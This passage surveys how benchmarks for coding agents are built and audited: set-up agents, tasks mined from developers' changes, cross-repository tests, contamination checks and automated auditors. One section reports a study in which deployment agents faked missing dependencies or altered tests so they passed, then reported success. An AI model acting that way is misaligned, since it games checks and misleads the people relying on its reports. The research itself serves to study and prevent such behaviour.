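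SetupX reuses earlier fixes. It stores each fix with the error messages it applies to, some advice, the commands and a count of how often it has helped. It takes a snapshot of the container before trying a fix, so the agent can go back to any earlier snapshot if the fix causes trouble several steps later. At the end, a "prosecutor" agent looks for faults in the environment, and a "judge" agent runs a command or two to confirm or dismiss each one.

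By this standard, SetupX set up 92 of the 100 repositories, compared with 73 for Claude Code and 82 for SetupX without its stored fixes. Replacing SetupX's language model with Claude Opus 4.6 cost more than ten times as much, and the result was still 92. Zhou and colleagues also tested 22 groups of related repositories, with three people rating each result. SetupX produced a full working set-up in 6 groups and Qwen Code in 1, though both completed at least most of the set-up in 17. Getting several repositories to run together is therefore often the hard part, even before anyone sets a task.

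The same study directly compares inspecting an environment with using it. EnvBench, an earlier benchmark for repository set-up, checks for missing imports by analysing the code without running it. Of the repositories set up with its tool, 90% passed that check, but only 38% passed when the prosecutor tried to import the packages inside the container. *EnvAgent* (2026) also points out that a container can build successfully and still have the wrong version of a dependency or lack a program that the software needs.

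Chen and colleagues print a trajectory that shows how much work a badly prepared environment can cause. It comes from their later evaluation of the generated software agents, not from the audit. An agent working with AiZynthFinder, which plans the synthesis of chemical compounds, needed python-docx, a package for handling Word files.

The agent first called pip, the usual Python installer, at two locations where it didn't exist. It then tried to run pip through the environment's Python and found that the environment had no pip. This is common, because uv leaves pip out of the environments it creates unless the user asks for it. The agent switched to uv, which installed python-docx, but not where the script could use it. It then added a folder to the script's search path by hand, which fixed one import but revealed that another package was missing. It undid the edit and ran `uv sync`, which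 makes an environment match the project's list of packages. This removed 170 packages and installed 15, so the agent had to reinstall several core packages before it could put python-docx in the right place.

Altogether, this took 22 package operations and 6.5 minutes. A task with such an environment can be solved, so an audit would correctly return true. But the makers could see from the log that every later agent would have to repeat this work, and they could fix the environment so that the task tests chemistry software rather than package management.

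### When an agent fakes what is missing

The makers learn little from a run if the agent hides a failure. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) tested this with small repositories that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, such as one on a private server that required a password. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake replacement or changed the tests. Repo2Run and SetupX both usually did one or the other, and both still marked most of those runs as successful. In a modified version of a real project, SetupX couldn't find a secret key, so it invented one and changed the test to expect a signature made with it.

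Forbidding the agent to fake the package reduced the faking but did not stop it. With no rule against it, SetupX faked the package in all 16 runs. When Matter added a rule to the prompt, which also said to report the problem instead, SetupX still faked it in 15 of 24 runs. When the same rule was in the repository's guide for contributors, it did so in 21 of 24. Combining a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report worked better. With both in a simple agent that Matter built for the purpose, neither of the two models tested cheated in any of 16 runs. To make this work in SetupX and Repo2Run, Matter had to give the agent a dedicated reporting tool, and Repo2Run also needed a new prompt with less emphasis on passing tests.

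These results support Chen and colleagues' framing of their audit, in which the prompt forbids fabrication and treats an early stop as a good outcome. But their agent reports problems in an ordinary JSON file, not through a special tool. Having such a tool made a difference in Matter's experiments, so the prompt alone doesn't guarantee that the agent was honest. The makers can at least check for fake packages, because an accurate log would include the commands that created them.

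### When the author runs its own task

For tasks that use a single repository, the agent that writes the tasks also supplies the expected answers. It works in a fresh environment named after the repository and bases each success criterion on the file its first run produces. From the second run, it records the exact commands and their outputs, what the final file looks like, and what an agent should say when handing over the file. The judge later uses these notes as the expected answer.

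An answer obtained this way is one the software can produce, but it may be wrong. For example, if camelot dropped the last row during the author's run, the expected table would lack that row too.

Deleting the tasks that the agent can't finish keeps them out of the benchmark but also discards the evidence of what went wrong. The audit for chains is better in this respect, because the search agent gets a full record of the failure and can use it to correct the task.

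Chen and colleagues don't say how many tasks they rejected after the runs and the human review, or why, so readers can't tell from the paper how often the audit exposed an impossible task or how many faults it left for the reviewers to find.

### How many tasks fail when somebody runs them

Other teams do publish such figures, mostly for tasks they generated to train agents. Shi and colleagues give the fullest account. They started with 7,852 task ideas, and the container worked on the first build for 6,630 of them. Up to three rounds of repair fixed another 874. The team then removed 58 candidates for reasons such as weak checkers and ambiguous deliverables, which left 7,446.

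Each task had to pass four checks: the container had to build, the checker had to reject the untouched environment, the reference solution had to run from a clean start, and the checker had to accept the result. On the first attempt, 2,856 tasks passed. Another 3,222 passed after up to five rounds of repair, and the remaining 1,368 never passed. If the team had released the tasks without running them, about three in five would have had a fault in at least one part.

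Several other pipelines use different criteria. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, keep a task only if OpenAI's o3 model can solve it. Pan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Task*, have the writing agent build, run and correct its own task inside a container until the checks pass. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the language model, describes a pipeline that writes command-line tasks and builds their containers. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) covers machine-learning tasks and uses separate runs for the task's data and for the environment that scores the answers.

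| Pipeline | What a task has to pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, first attempt | The four checks above | 2,856 of 7,446 (38%) |
| Shi and colleagues, after repairs | The same four checks | 6,078 of 7,446 (82%) |
| Gandhi and colleagues | At least one success in 16 attempts by o3 | About half; 3,255 kept |
| Pan and colleagues | Checks for completeness and consistency, after the agent's own corrections | Over 85% |
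| *GLM-5* | Correct construction of the container | Over 90% |
| *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* | Runs of the data and scoring environment, with up to five and three attempts | 1,106 of 1,200 (92%) |

These rates differ largely because the teams count different things. Containers usually build, with a success rate of 84% of the original ideas for Shi and colleagues and over 90% for GLM-5. Far more tasks fail when the instruction, solution and checker must work together in the container, so a team that stops once the container builds will miss most of the faults. Repairs also make a large difference, as the two rows for Shi and colleagues show. The figure for Pan and colleagues already includes the agent's own corrections.

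The half that Gandhi and colleagues discarded includes both impossible tasks and tasks that were too hard for o3, a 2025 model. Current models would presumably solve some of the tasks it failed. Pan and colleagues also report that a model solved their tasks in 35.6% of attempts, but this measures difficulty and doesn't directly show how many tasks were faulty.

*TerminalWorld* kept 1,530 tasks from 80,870 recordings, which is under 2%, but the pool consisted of raw recordings, not finished tasks that somebody had run. *Change2Task* (2026) started with 1,130 changes that developers had made and turned 900 of them (80%) into verified tasks, so a fifth of the candidates did not become verified tasks even though the original work was certainly possible.

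None of these figures is for chains that pass files through several repositories, where the rates should, if anything, be worse.

The machine-learning pipeline also gives some idea of how much a run can miss. Of its 1,200 tasks, 94 failed during execution. The other 1,106 ran, but the team rejected 194 of them after checking the scores from the scoring environment.

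## The case for building tasks from changes developers made

Much of this repairing and discarding is necessary because agents make the tasks up. Some researchers prefer to build tasks from changes that developers have already made. Such a change shows that the work was possible and that the people who did and accepted it thought it was worth doing. The tests also come from programmers who knew the software. The agent only has to rebuild an environment in which the change works.

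Mistakes in that job are fairly easy to catch, because most of the project's tests should pass once the environment is right, and the agent didn't write those tests. The rainfall chain from camelot through RapidFuzz to bottle has no such outside standard. When an agent can't rebuild the environment for an old change, the makers lose a candidate task but don't release a broken one.

### How CrossSWE finds its tasks

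CrossSWE applies this approach to changes that span repositories. It has 171 tasks from 165 repositories in 13 programming languages. To find them, Chen and colleagues searched active GitHub projects for changes made between January 2025 and September 2026. They went through merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers accepted), bug reports, individual saved changes and discussions of new releases. They looked for links from one project to work in another, and for related pairs such as a client and its server.

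This wide search returned many unsuitable candidates, so people read the records behind each one. They kept a candidate only if the records showed a concrete change with real code in at least two repositories. A patch in one project and a line in another's release notes did not count. They also dropped candidates with ambiguous evidence.

For each remaining candidate, the team built one Docker container with all the repositories as they were before the change and everything needed to run them, so a test can use code from all of them at once. The container given to the tested agent has no patches, hidden tests or files built from the repaired versions, since a leftover compiled package could reveal the solution.

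### Testing whether every repository matters

Two projects may change at the same time without the task needing both changes. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues test for what they call joint necessity. Each of the N repositories can be either original or patched, and they run the target fail-to-pass tests in all 2^N combinations. The tests must pass when every repository is patched and fail in the other 2^N − 1 combinations.

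The login fault in oauth2-proxy and Higress, described earlier, gives four combinations:

| oauth2-proxy | Higress | What happens to the cookies | Target tests must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | They end up merged in one header | Fail |
| Patched | Original | oauth2-proxy keeps a list, but Higress doesn't send the items separately | Fail |
| Original | Patched | Higress could send them separately, but oauth2-proxy has already merged them | Fail |
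| Patched | Patched | Each cookie gets its own header | Pass |

An ordinary before-and-after check covers only the top and bottom rows. If the tests also passed in the second row, an agent could ignore Higress and still get full marks. Of the 171 tasks, 165 involve two repositories, five involve three and one involves five. A complete check therefore requires 4, 8 or 32 combinations per task, or 732 in total.

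The test covers only the developers' own patches, though. Another programmer might repair the login in Higress alone by splitting the merged header again. If the hidden tests check only the final behaviour, that repair would pass too. Joint necessity therefore means only that no smaller subset of these patches is enough.

The pattern in the table also depends on what the tests cover. If two unrelated patches each came with a test of their own repository, applying only one patch would leave the other repository's test failing. If one failing test is enough to count as a failure, the unrelated pair would produce the same table as the cookie repair. We know the changes belong together because people screened them beforehand.

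### How agents do on these tasks

The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.48% of the CrossSWE tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52.63%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.29%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 45.03% and GLM-5.3 Flash 43.86%. The tasks are large. In CrossSWE, 56.1% of the developers' solutions change more than ten files, compared with 6% in SWE-Bench Pro.

To see how much of the difficulty comes from coordinating repositories, Chen and colleagues split the 165 two-repository tasks into 330 tasks that each require a change to only one repository. Both repositories stayed in the container. The success rate rose to 64.55% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 61.81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol's average number of steps fell from 33 to 19.

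The success rate inevitably drops from half a task to a whole one, because the agent has to get both halves right. If GPT-6.1 Sol's successes on the two halves were independent, it would solve about 0.6455² ≈ 42% of the joint tasks, but it did much better. Perhaps the two halves of a task tend to be equally hard, or perhaps working on one half helps with the other.

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark of this kind, collected 120 changes across repositories, half of them bug fixes and half new features. The best of seven combinations of model and supporting software solved 42.5%. The benchmark allows a more direct comparison because, on 89 of the tasks, the team gave the same agent the same prompt in two settings. In one, a single run could work on all the repositories. In the other, each repository got its own run, which had no access to the others, and all the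 runs had to succeed.

The single run solved 36 tasks, while the separate runs solved 32 and made three times as many requests to the model. Separate runs solved more of the 29 bug fixes (13 to 10), often because the single run had left out one of the repositories. The single run solved more of the 60 features (26 to 19). In a task on two Ansible projects, the agent working on both read the database table and field names in one and used them in the other. The agent that saw only one project guessed the names incorrectly.

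In CrossSWE, the most common failure for all five models was inconsistency between repositories, such as mismatched data formats. It accounted for 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, 41.2% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's and 29.2% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. A case in WideSWE shows why tests the agent didn't write are valuable here. An agent had to make two programs exchange information about an error. It made both programs use plain text for the error's name, although the task called for a structured record. The agent's own tests also used plain text, so they passed, and only the hidden tests exposed the mistake. An agent that had invented this task and then run it could easily have accepted the wrong format as the expected answer.

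### Rebuilding old environments

Old changes are easy to find, since GitHub keeps them. Getting the software from that time to run again is harder, but agents now do much of that work. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) describes SetUpAgent, an early system that does this for Python projects.

SetUpAgent first uses a language model to extract installation and test commands from the README, the contributor guide, linked web pages and continuous integration configuration files. It then installs the packages with uv, excluding any version released after the date of the bug report. Without this cutoff, a repair from 2022 might run against packages from 2025 and fail for unrelated reasons.

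SetUpAgent tries the commands in a clean container. When something fails, a language model attributes the failure to the Python version, the installation or the test command and proposes a correction, for up to four rounds. SetUpAgent accepts the environment if a model judges that the tests ran properly and at least 95% of them passed. On one set of 154 repositories, it succeeded with 44, compared with 11 without the rounds of correction.

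The team inspected five of the failures by hand, and all five came from build errors. In four, the installation instructions were at least two links away from the repository. In three, the only documented way to run the tests required its own Docker containers, which SetUpAgent didn't support.

*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 11 languages. Its agent writes the recipe for each container by filling in details such as package versions in a template that people have checked. It has up to five attempts to correct a failed build. On the same 2,377 Python pull requests, this method produced 2.37 times as many working environments as SetUpAgent.

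Extracting the test results also takes care, because projects report them in many formats. When no standard parser fits, a language model writes one. The system then plants a failure in the tests and checks whether the new parser reports it. Without these custom parsers, the benchmark would have had 16% fewer tasks.

SWE-Bench++ runs the tests on three versions of the repository: the original, the original with the new tests added, and the finished change. The second version often fails to build because the new tests call code that doesn't exist yet. Earlier pipelines discarded such cases, but SWE-Bench++ keeps them as feature requests and counts the added tests that pass on the finished version as fail-to-pass tests. This brings in feature work that bug-fix benchmarks mostly miss. Feature requests made up 38.5% of a sample of its issues, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench. But such tests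 can reject a correct solution because it uses different names, as *SWE-Factory* warns. In those cases, SWE-Bench++ copies the required names from the developers' patch into the instruction as hints.

The system also builds each environment three times and runs the developers' solution three times, and it drops any task whose results vary. A language model then checks whether the instruction and the tests match. Finally, the system examines failed attempts by strong models for signs that the task caused the failure.

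Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these collections, *SWE-rebench V2*. They started with 29.5 million pull requests and kept the 583,809 that had tests, a linked issue and a suitable repository. An agent works out the set-up for each repository's most recent task, and the pipeline reuses it for the older ones. This saves a lot of work, but an older version may need a different set-up.

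In the main run, the team allowed one attempt per repository, and only about a fifth of the repositories worked. In a separate test on 103 tasks with known set-ups, the best agent reproduced the right fail-to-pass tests 27.1% of the time on one attempt, and at least once in ten attempts for 62.7% of the tasks. The corresponding figures for a fixed sequence of steps without an agent were 12.1% and 15.7%. Many of the discarded changes would therefore probably have run if the agent had tried again.

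| Collection | Candidate changes | Environment and tests worked | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEE-Bench, built with SetUpAgent | 2,115 | 1,513 | 885 (42%) |
| SWE-Bench++ | 137,048 | 28,513 | 11,133 (8%) |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 583,809 | 41,349 | 32,079 (5%) |

The rows aren't fully comparable. SWEE-Bench starts from the 514 repositories, out of 2,377, where SetUpAgent had already succeeded once. For SWE-rebench V2, the third column counts only changes with at least one fail-to-pass test, a condition SWEE-Bench applies in the last step.

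A failed set-up is only weak evidence against a mined task, so the main problem with a low yield is that it biases the selection towards software that is easy to install. In SWE-Bench++, set-up succeeded for 41% of candidates in Python and Go but only about 10% in C, C++ and C#. SWE-rebench V2 also requires everything to fit in one container, which excludes many systems made of several services, a natural source of tasks across repositories.

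A working environment doesn't guarantee a clear instruction, so Badertdinov and colleagues also ask three language models whether each issue gives enough information to write a solution. The pipeline drops the task if any model answers no. To choose a prompt, the team compared the models' answers with human ratings of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. With the chosen prompt, 83% of the tasks that a single model flagged as vague were also vague according to the human raters, but the model found only 10% of the vague tasks. In a test with a different prompt, tasks were flagged only when three models agreed. Human raters considered 88% of those flagged tasks vague, and the method found 6% of the vague tasks.

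The pipeline's actual rule is stricter and should catch more. It removed 9,270 of 41,349 tasks, or 22%. However, the reported figures imply that the human raters found about 38% of the SWE-bench tasks vague. If the newly mined issues are similar, many vague ones are still in the collection.

### What models may have seen already

Mined tasks are public, so models may remember them from training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They showed each model the task's identifier and a few pieces of the issue, then gradually revealed more, without letting it see the repository. People judged whether the answers contained details the model couldn't have got from the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of prior knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual patch or tests.

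The researchers then disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting some passages without changing what the software did. Success rates fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points across four models. On 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, that model solved 17.27% with or without the disguise. This suggests that the earlier drops occurred because the models had been relying on familiar names, not because the disguise made the work harder, though a test of one model on 110 tasks could easily miss a small effect.

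Models can recall long stretches of code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents rebuild public projects from a specification, then measures what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also occur in the original (tokens are words, symbols or parts of them). The highest share was 98% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The usual answer to contamination is to use changes made after a model's training data ends. SWE-Bench++ dates every task to allow this. The benefit seems to depend on how well known the projects are. Vergopoulos and colleagues found that an agent using GPT-4o solved 12.2% of older tasks from popular applications and 7.2% of those from after the model's cut-off. On their more obscure projects, the two rates were nearly the same, at 15.4% and 15.2%. But as new models are trained on more recent data, fewer tasks fall after their cut-offs, so a benchmark of changes since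 January 2025, such as CrossSWE, will gradually lose this protection. An invented task at least has no published solution when it is first released.

### How few changes span repositories

Recent changes that span several repositories are scarce, which makes them harder to rely on. WideSWE started with 1,729,171 merged pull requests in 103 groups of related projects, of which 109,233 linked to another repository in the same group. Removing duplicates and changes without tests left 4,437 candidate groups of changes, of which 2,188 were recent enough. People judged that 635 of those were real joint changes. Only 240 of the 635 would run, and 192 had a suitable test for every repository. The final 120 include all 60 bug fixes and a selection of the features.

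Even these tasks span few repositories. In WideSWE, 107 tasks involve two repositories and 13 involve three, and CrossSWE has one task with more than three. SW-A²-Bench has chains of six or more steps. More agents and computing power won't produce wider tasks from developers' changes, because developers have to make those changes first.

Mining developers' changes is a good way to find tasks that alter several repositories, but it may never turn up tasks that use them in sequence. A person who carries out the rainfall chain changes none of the three projects, so there is no pull request to mine. *TerminalWorld* finds traces of such work in recordings of terminal sessions, but most people don't record their sessions.

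One response is to use real changes to train a model that creates new tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, reversed 13,407 real repairs from 688 repositories, so that each showed how correct code could become faulty. They trained a small model on these examples to plant similar faults in other code and, as in *SWE-Hub*, kept only the faults that the tests caught. Three experienced engineers compared the planted faults with real SWE-bench Verified issues and judged the planted fault more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% of pairs for one version of the model and 61.2% for the other.

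That is a surprisingly good result, since a perfect imitation should score about 50%. It also shows that a fault can look realistic even though no developer made it. Agents solved far fewer of these tasks than of the real ones, which the researchers take as a sign of difficulty. But a language model wrote the issue descriptions from the faulty code and a failing test, so missing information could explain some of the failures. Each planted fault is also confined to one repository.

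### Old tests and new instructions

Developers write for colleagues who already know the project, so their messages about a change can be very short. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one that reads only "refactor auth module". The benchmark covers refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does. Experts, helped by language models, write each instruction from scratch and check that it covers everything the tests require. They also remove tests that only one particular implementation would pass. Only 170 of 29,782 candidates passed every stage.

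CrossSWE follows this method. Its instructions describe the fault and the desired behaviour across the repositories without revealing the solution, and people check them against the original records and the tests. But whoever rewrites an instruction has seen the solution and must decide which details to include. In the cookie example, suppose a hidden test of Higress supplied the cookies as a list, and the instruction required only that logins work again. An agent could make both programs exchange the cookies in some other form, repair the login and still fail the test.

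Keeping the original wording also causes problems. Issues sometimes contain the solution, and Wang, Ramalho and colleagues cite an analysis in which 32.67% of agents' successful repairs had this kind of help. The text may also omit details that the tests require. The WideSWE team kept as much of the developers' wording as possible but had to revise the tests in 88 of the 120 tasks. In 87, the tests required a particular implementation, such as the exact text of an error message. In 16, they checked for extras that nobody had requested. One calendar task asked for separate default reminders for ordinary and all-day events, but the developers had also added three new preset reminder times, and their tests checked for those too.

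These figures weaken the claim that a repository's history supplies a checker as well as a solution. Developers wrote the tests to confirm their own patch, and nearly three-quarters of the tasks needed changes before the tests were a fair check of anyone else's patch. The team confirmed that the revised tests still rejected the original code and accepted the developers' solution. The unrevised tests had done that too, so two people also had to agree that each revision removed only what the task didn't ask for.

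## The case for checking a task's parts against one another

Running the developers' patches didn't expose WideSWE's overly specific tests, because each patch already contained whatever its tests checked for. To find those tests, somebody had to compare them with the instruction.

In many defective tasks, each part looks fine by itself but doesn't match the others. In the rainfall task whose makers preferred millimetres, the reference run passes every time, but a reader who compares the script with the instruction will see that the script does a conversion the instruction doesn't include.

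The makers can easily miss this because they know about the conversion and may think it too obvious to mention. Tu and colleagues attribute many benchmark defects to "solution fixation", the tendency to stay anchored to one's own way of solving a problem. A language model that had no part in writing the task can read all its files for less than a dollar. It makes sense to do this before release if it can find faults that no number of successful reference runs would reveal.

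One example is a task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from several sciences. The instruction tells the agent to analyse `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv` and runs well on that file. An agent that follows the instruction looks for different data, and the checker compares its answer with results from a file not mentioned in the instruction. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks in several rounds without catching this mismatch.

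### BenchGuard's six phases

Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard to find such mismatches. It puts the instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and environment details into one prompt, and a language model returns a list of findings in a single call. BenchGuard also runs a few fixed checks that don't use a model.

The prompt divides the reading into six phases:

1. Work out from the instruction what the task should produce.
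2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instruction.
3. Trace the evaluation script and ask whether it measures what the instruction requests.
4. Look for gaps and contradictions in the instruction.
5. Look for wrong paths, missing packages and excessive demands on resources.
6. Merge duplicates, separate unrelated problems and write the findings.

In phase four, the model has to ignore anything an agent could discover by inspecting the container, such as a column name. It should report a missing threshold or statistical method, because no file would reveal either. In phase six, two findings count as one if a single fix would remove both.

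Each finding includes citations to lines of code, a suggested repair and a severity from low to critical. The model also estimates the probability that the defect is real. BenchGuard labels findings "confirmed" at 0.8 or above, "likely" from 0.55 and "possible" from 0.3, and drops the rest. "Confirmed" is a poor label, since it only means the model was confident. Tu and colleagues warn that these probabilities aren't calibrated, so findings rated 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

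The findings fall into four categories with 14 subcategories. The examples below are defects that the ScienceAgentBench team confirmed.

| Category | Subcategories | Confirmed example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong logic; wrong data handling; wrong output format | The solution computes the wrong deforestation rate |
| Evaluation | Bias towards one implementation; mismatch with the instruction; valid formats not handled; wrong tolerance; random variation not handled | The script looks for drug names, but the instruction asks for SMILES, a text code for chemical structures |
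| Instruction | Missing information; contradiction; impossible request | The instruction names the wrong data file |
| Environment | Missing or conflicting packages; wrong paths; too few resources | None |

Three of the five evaluation subcategories describe only ways of rejecting correct work. A checker that accepts a blank image would have to go under "mismatch" or "wrong tolerance", so a model using this list may be more likely to miss checkers that are too lax. The prompt also has the model classify a defect as an instruction defect whenever it could belong to either the instruction or the solution. This is often sensible, but the number of instruction defects then partly reflects this rule.

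### What BenchGuard found

ScienceAgentBench confirmed 12 defects, seven of them in instructions. This is good evidence that the defects are real and that a model can find problems careful reviewers missed.

It is much weaker evidence of how many defects BenchGuard misses. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 confirmed defects from the task files alone, four other models found seven each, and the five together found 11. But the list of 12 came from the same auditing project, so any defects that no model noticed would be missing from the list and wouldn't affect these rates. Tu and colleagues therefore call the 12 confirmed discoveries and don't treat them as an independent measure of recall, the share of all defects that an audit finds.

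BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, gives a better estimate. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and changed the question, the answer or both in 17. Tu and colleagues divided these changes into 24 issues. The five models together matched 20 of them exactly (83.3%) and another three in part. The audit of all 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

That result depends on using all five models. Claude Opus 4.6, again the best single model, matched 13 of the 24 issues, and only 11 were matched by at least three models. Combining the models also produced 383 findings, nearly eight per task, though many were duplicates. Of the 24 issues, 21 were instructions with missing information and three were errors in the reference solution. The 83.3% therefore shows that the models are good at noticing when instructions leave out information, but it isn't evidence that they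 can detect faulty checkers or broken environments.

The experts weren't a perfect standard either. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples, KL3 and WL3, that the instruction never mentioned. All five models detected this, but the experts had not corrected it. In another, the experts had added a rule that the answer must be a decimal, although the judge already accepted percentages.

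Tu and colleagues reviewed all 272 findings that matched none of the experts' changes. Only 24 were strong candidates for real defects, and these were in five tasks. The largest group was 112 objections to the scoring, none of which showed that it would do any harm. Because each finding cites its evidence, the review took less than an hour.

Comparing the parts also can't reveal a mistake the software made when it produced the expected answer, such as omitting the last row of a rainfall table. The solution and the checker would still agree, so someone would have to compare the table with the PDF to find the error. BenchGuard's results don't cover tasks like the rainfall chain, and Tu and colleagues leave benchmarks based on repairing repositories to future work.

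### An auditor that opens the files

BenchGuard's model can use only what fits into its prompt, which is a serious limit for tasks that span several large repositories. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), in which an agent looks through the files itself.

The first agent, the evidence collector, downloads a benchmark's code, data and paper. Benchmarks store their tasks differently. Terminal-Bench has a folder for each task, while SWE-bench keeps its tasks as entries in a data file. The collector writes and runs a script that converts every task into a record in the same format, containing the instruction, the reference answer, the locations of the solution and tests, and notes on how the grading works.

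A second agent, the auditor, then examines one task at a time in a fresh session. In the main study, the auditor was Claude Code running Opus 4.7. It must open files before making claims about them, and each finding must cite a path. On the rainfall chain, the auditor could search the RapidFuzz repository for `towns.csv` and find that the file doesn't exist, which someone reading only the task description could only suspect.

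ABA sorts findings along three axes: instruction, environment and evaluation. It rates their severity by a thought experiment in which five experienced developers receive only the prompt:

- **0, no issue:** most of them could produce a solution that the tests accept, or would fail only for lack of skill or time.
- **1, minor:** a competent developer could work out what the tests want, but only with deliberate effort, and some would choose another reasonable reading.
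- **2, major:** no amount of expertise would make up for what is missing or misleading, or the tests check something other than what the task describes.

A clear task that is very hard scores 0. The scale is therefore close to the second grade of solvability, under which a task is solvable if an agent can find a passing solution from the instruction and environment alone.

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must run Windows 3.11 in an emulator called QEMU and let other programs send it keystrokes. QEMU offers many ways to do this. The test sends keystrokes to `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, which the reference solution uses but the instruction never mentions. ABA rated this a major instruction issue, and a human reviewer agreed.

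ABA has two modes. In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's files, at a cost of about $0.60 per task. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents' attempts and the test output, which exposes more major issues.

### Four ways to sort the same faults

Other teams have sorted defects differently. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used five named categories and a miscellaneous one when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, used three for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Going by their definitions, five possible faults in the rainfall task would be classified like this:

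| Fault | Tu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues | Buchanan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker expects millimetres, which the instruction doesn't mention | Instruction | Instruction | Unstated test requirement | Instruction–verification mismatch |
| A blank image passes | Evaluation | Evaluation | Insufficient tests | Instruction–verification mismatch |
| The expected table lacks its last row | Reference solution | Evaluation | Contradiction between instruction and tests | Instruction–verification mismatch |
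| The instruction gives away part of the solution | No category of its own | No category of its own | Solution leakage | No category of its own |
| A package disappears from the internet after release | Environment | Environment | Verifier or environment defect | Task drift |

An audit's categories affect what auditors look for and what readers can learn from the totals. "Evaluation" covers both checkers that are too strict, which lower scores, and checkers that are too lax, which raise them. Dan and colleagues' categories mostly separate the two.

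Task drift deserves a separate category because detecting it calls for a different method. Of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that Buchanan and colleagues revised, 12 had drifted, 16 had a mismatch between instruction and checker, and eight had environment problems, with some tasks having more than one of these faults. When three inexpensive models audited the whole benchmark, they often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, with agreement, corrected for chance, between 0.21 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect. That isn't surprising, since a broken web address looks the same in a file as a working one. Buchanan and colleagues therefore detect drift by rerunning the reference solution instead of relying on the models' labels.

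### How common defects seem to be

Wang and colleagues ran ABA in static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, usually sampling the larger ones. ABA reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

Major issues affected 14.1% of 5,041 coding tasks, a lower rate than in most fields. The rate was 20.6% for 3,337 tasks that involve acting as an agent or using tools, and over 40% for medical and safety benchmarks. Wang and colleagues associate high rates with complicated environments and grading, but coding tasks also have complicated environments, and their rate was almost as low as that of mathematics (13.2%). Perhaps coding tasks have fewer issues because somebody had to run their reference solutions before release.

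The average for coding also combines very different rates. The auditor found major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened, but in 70 of 200 tasks from SWE-bench-Live, which continually collects new ones.

All these figures are counts of what a model reported. Some of its findings are wrong, and it must also have missed some defects. On Terminal-Bench 2, for example, the static audit found major issues in only five of the 89 tasks and minor ones in 19 more, whereas the maintainers revised 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, the audit flagged 227 of 731 tasks at either severity. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480, though for 223 of these the only task-specific change was to the grading files. The 14.1% is best read as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

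### How often the auditor is right

Wang and colleagues tested ABA against defects that others had identified. The Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers had proposed changes to 22 tasks, which contained 21 issues that an audit of this kind could reasonably find. Using Claude Opus 4.6 in trajectory mode, ABA made 24 findings in this comparison and exactly matched 14 of the issues. Its strict recall was 66.7% (14 of 21 issues), and its strict precision was 58.3% (14 of 24 findings). If partial matches count, recall rises to 81.0% and precision to 70.8%.

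The precision figure is probably too low, because a finding counts as wrong if it describes a real defect that the maintainers hadn't fixed. ABA also flagged 11 tasks outside the maintainers' list. Reviewers checked the 11 findings on seven of these tasks and fully agreed with eight of the findings.

The recall figure may be too high because it partly measures whether one model finds problems that another model helped to find. Wang and colleagues stress that the maintainers worked independently of ABA's findings, but the maintainers had also used language models. Buchanan and colleagues report that agents collected evidence, audited the tasks and drafted repairs for people to review. Of the 28 tasks finally revised, 14 contained problems that this audit had newly identified.

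Two further comparisons used the issues from BenchGuard's study. When both tools used Claude Opus 4.6, ABA exactly matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and BenchGuard matched 13. On ScienceAgentBench, both found 10 of the 12 issues. Opening the files seems to help a little on tasks whose main parts already fit into a prompt. ABA also flagged the SWE-bench Verified task whose tests import `get_annotation`, one of two tasks that OpenAI had highlighted as unfair.

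Wang and colleagues tested precision more directly by having people check 56 major findings from static audits of 12 prominent benchmarks (an appendix gives the number as 54). The reviewers fully agreed with 73% of these findings and at least partly agreed with 91%. For 30 minor findings, the rates were 63% and 83%. In trajectory mode, reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified. These samples are small, and the reviews were internal to the project.

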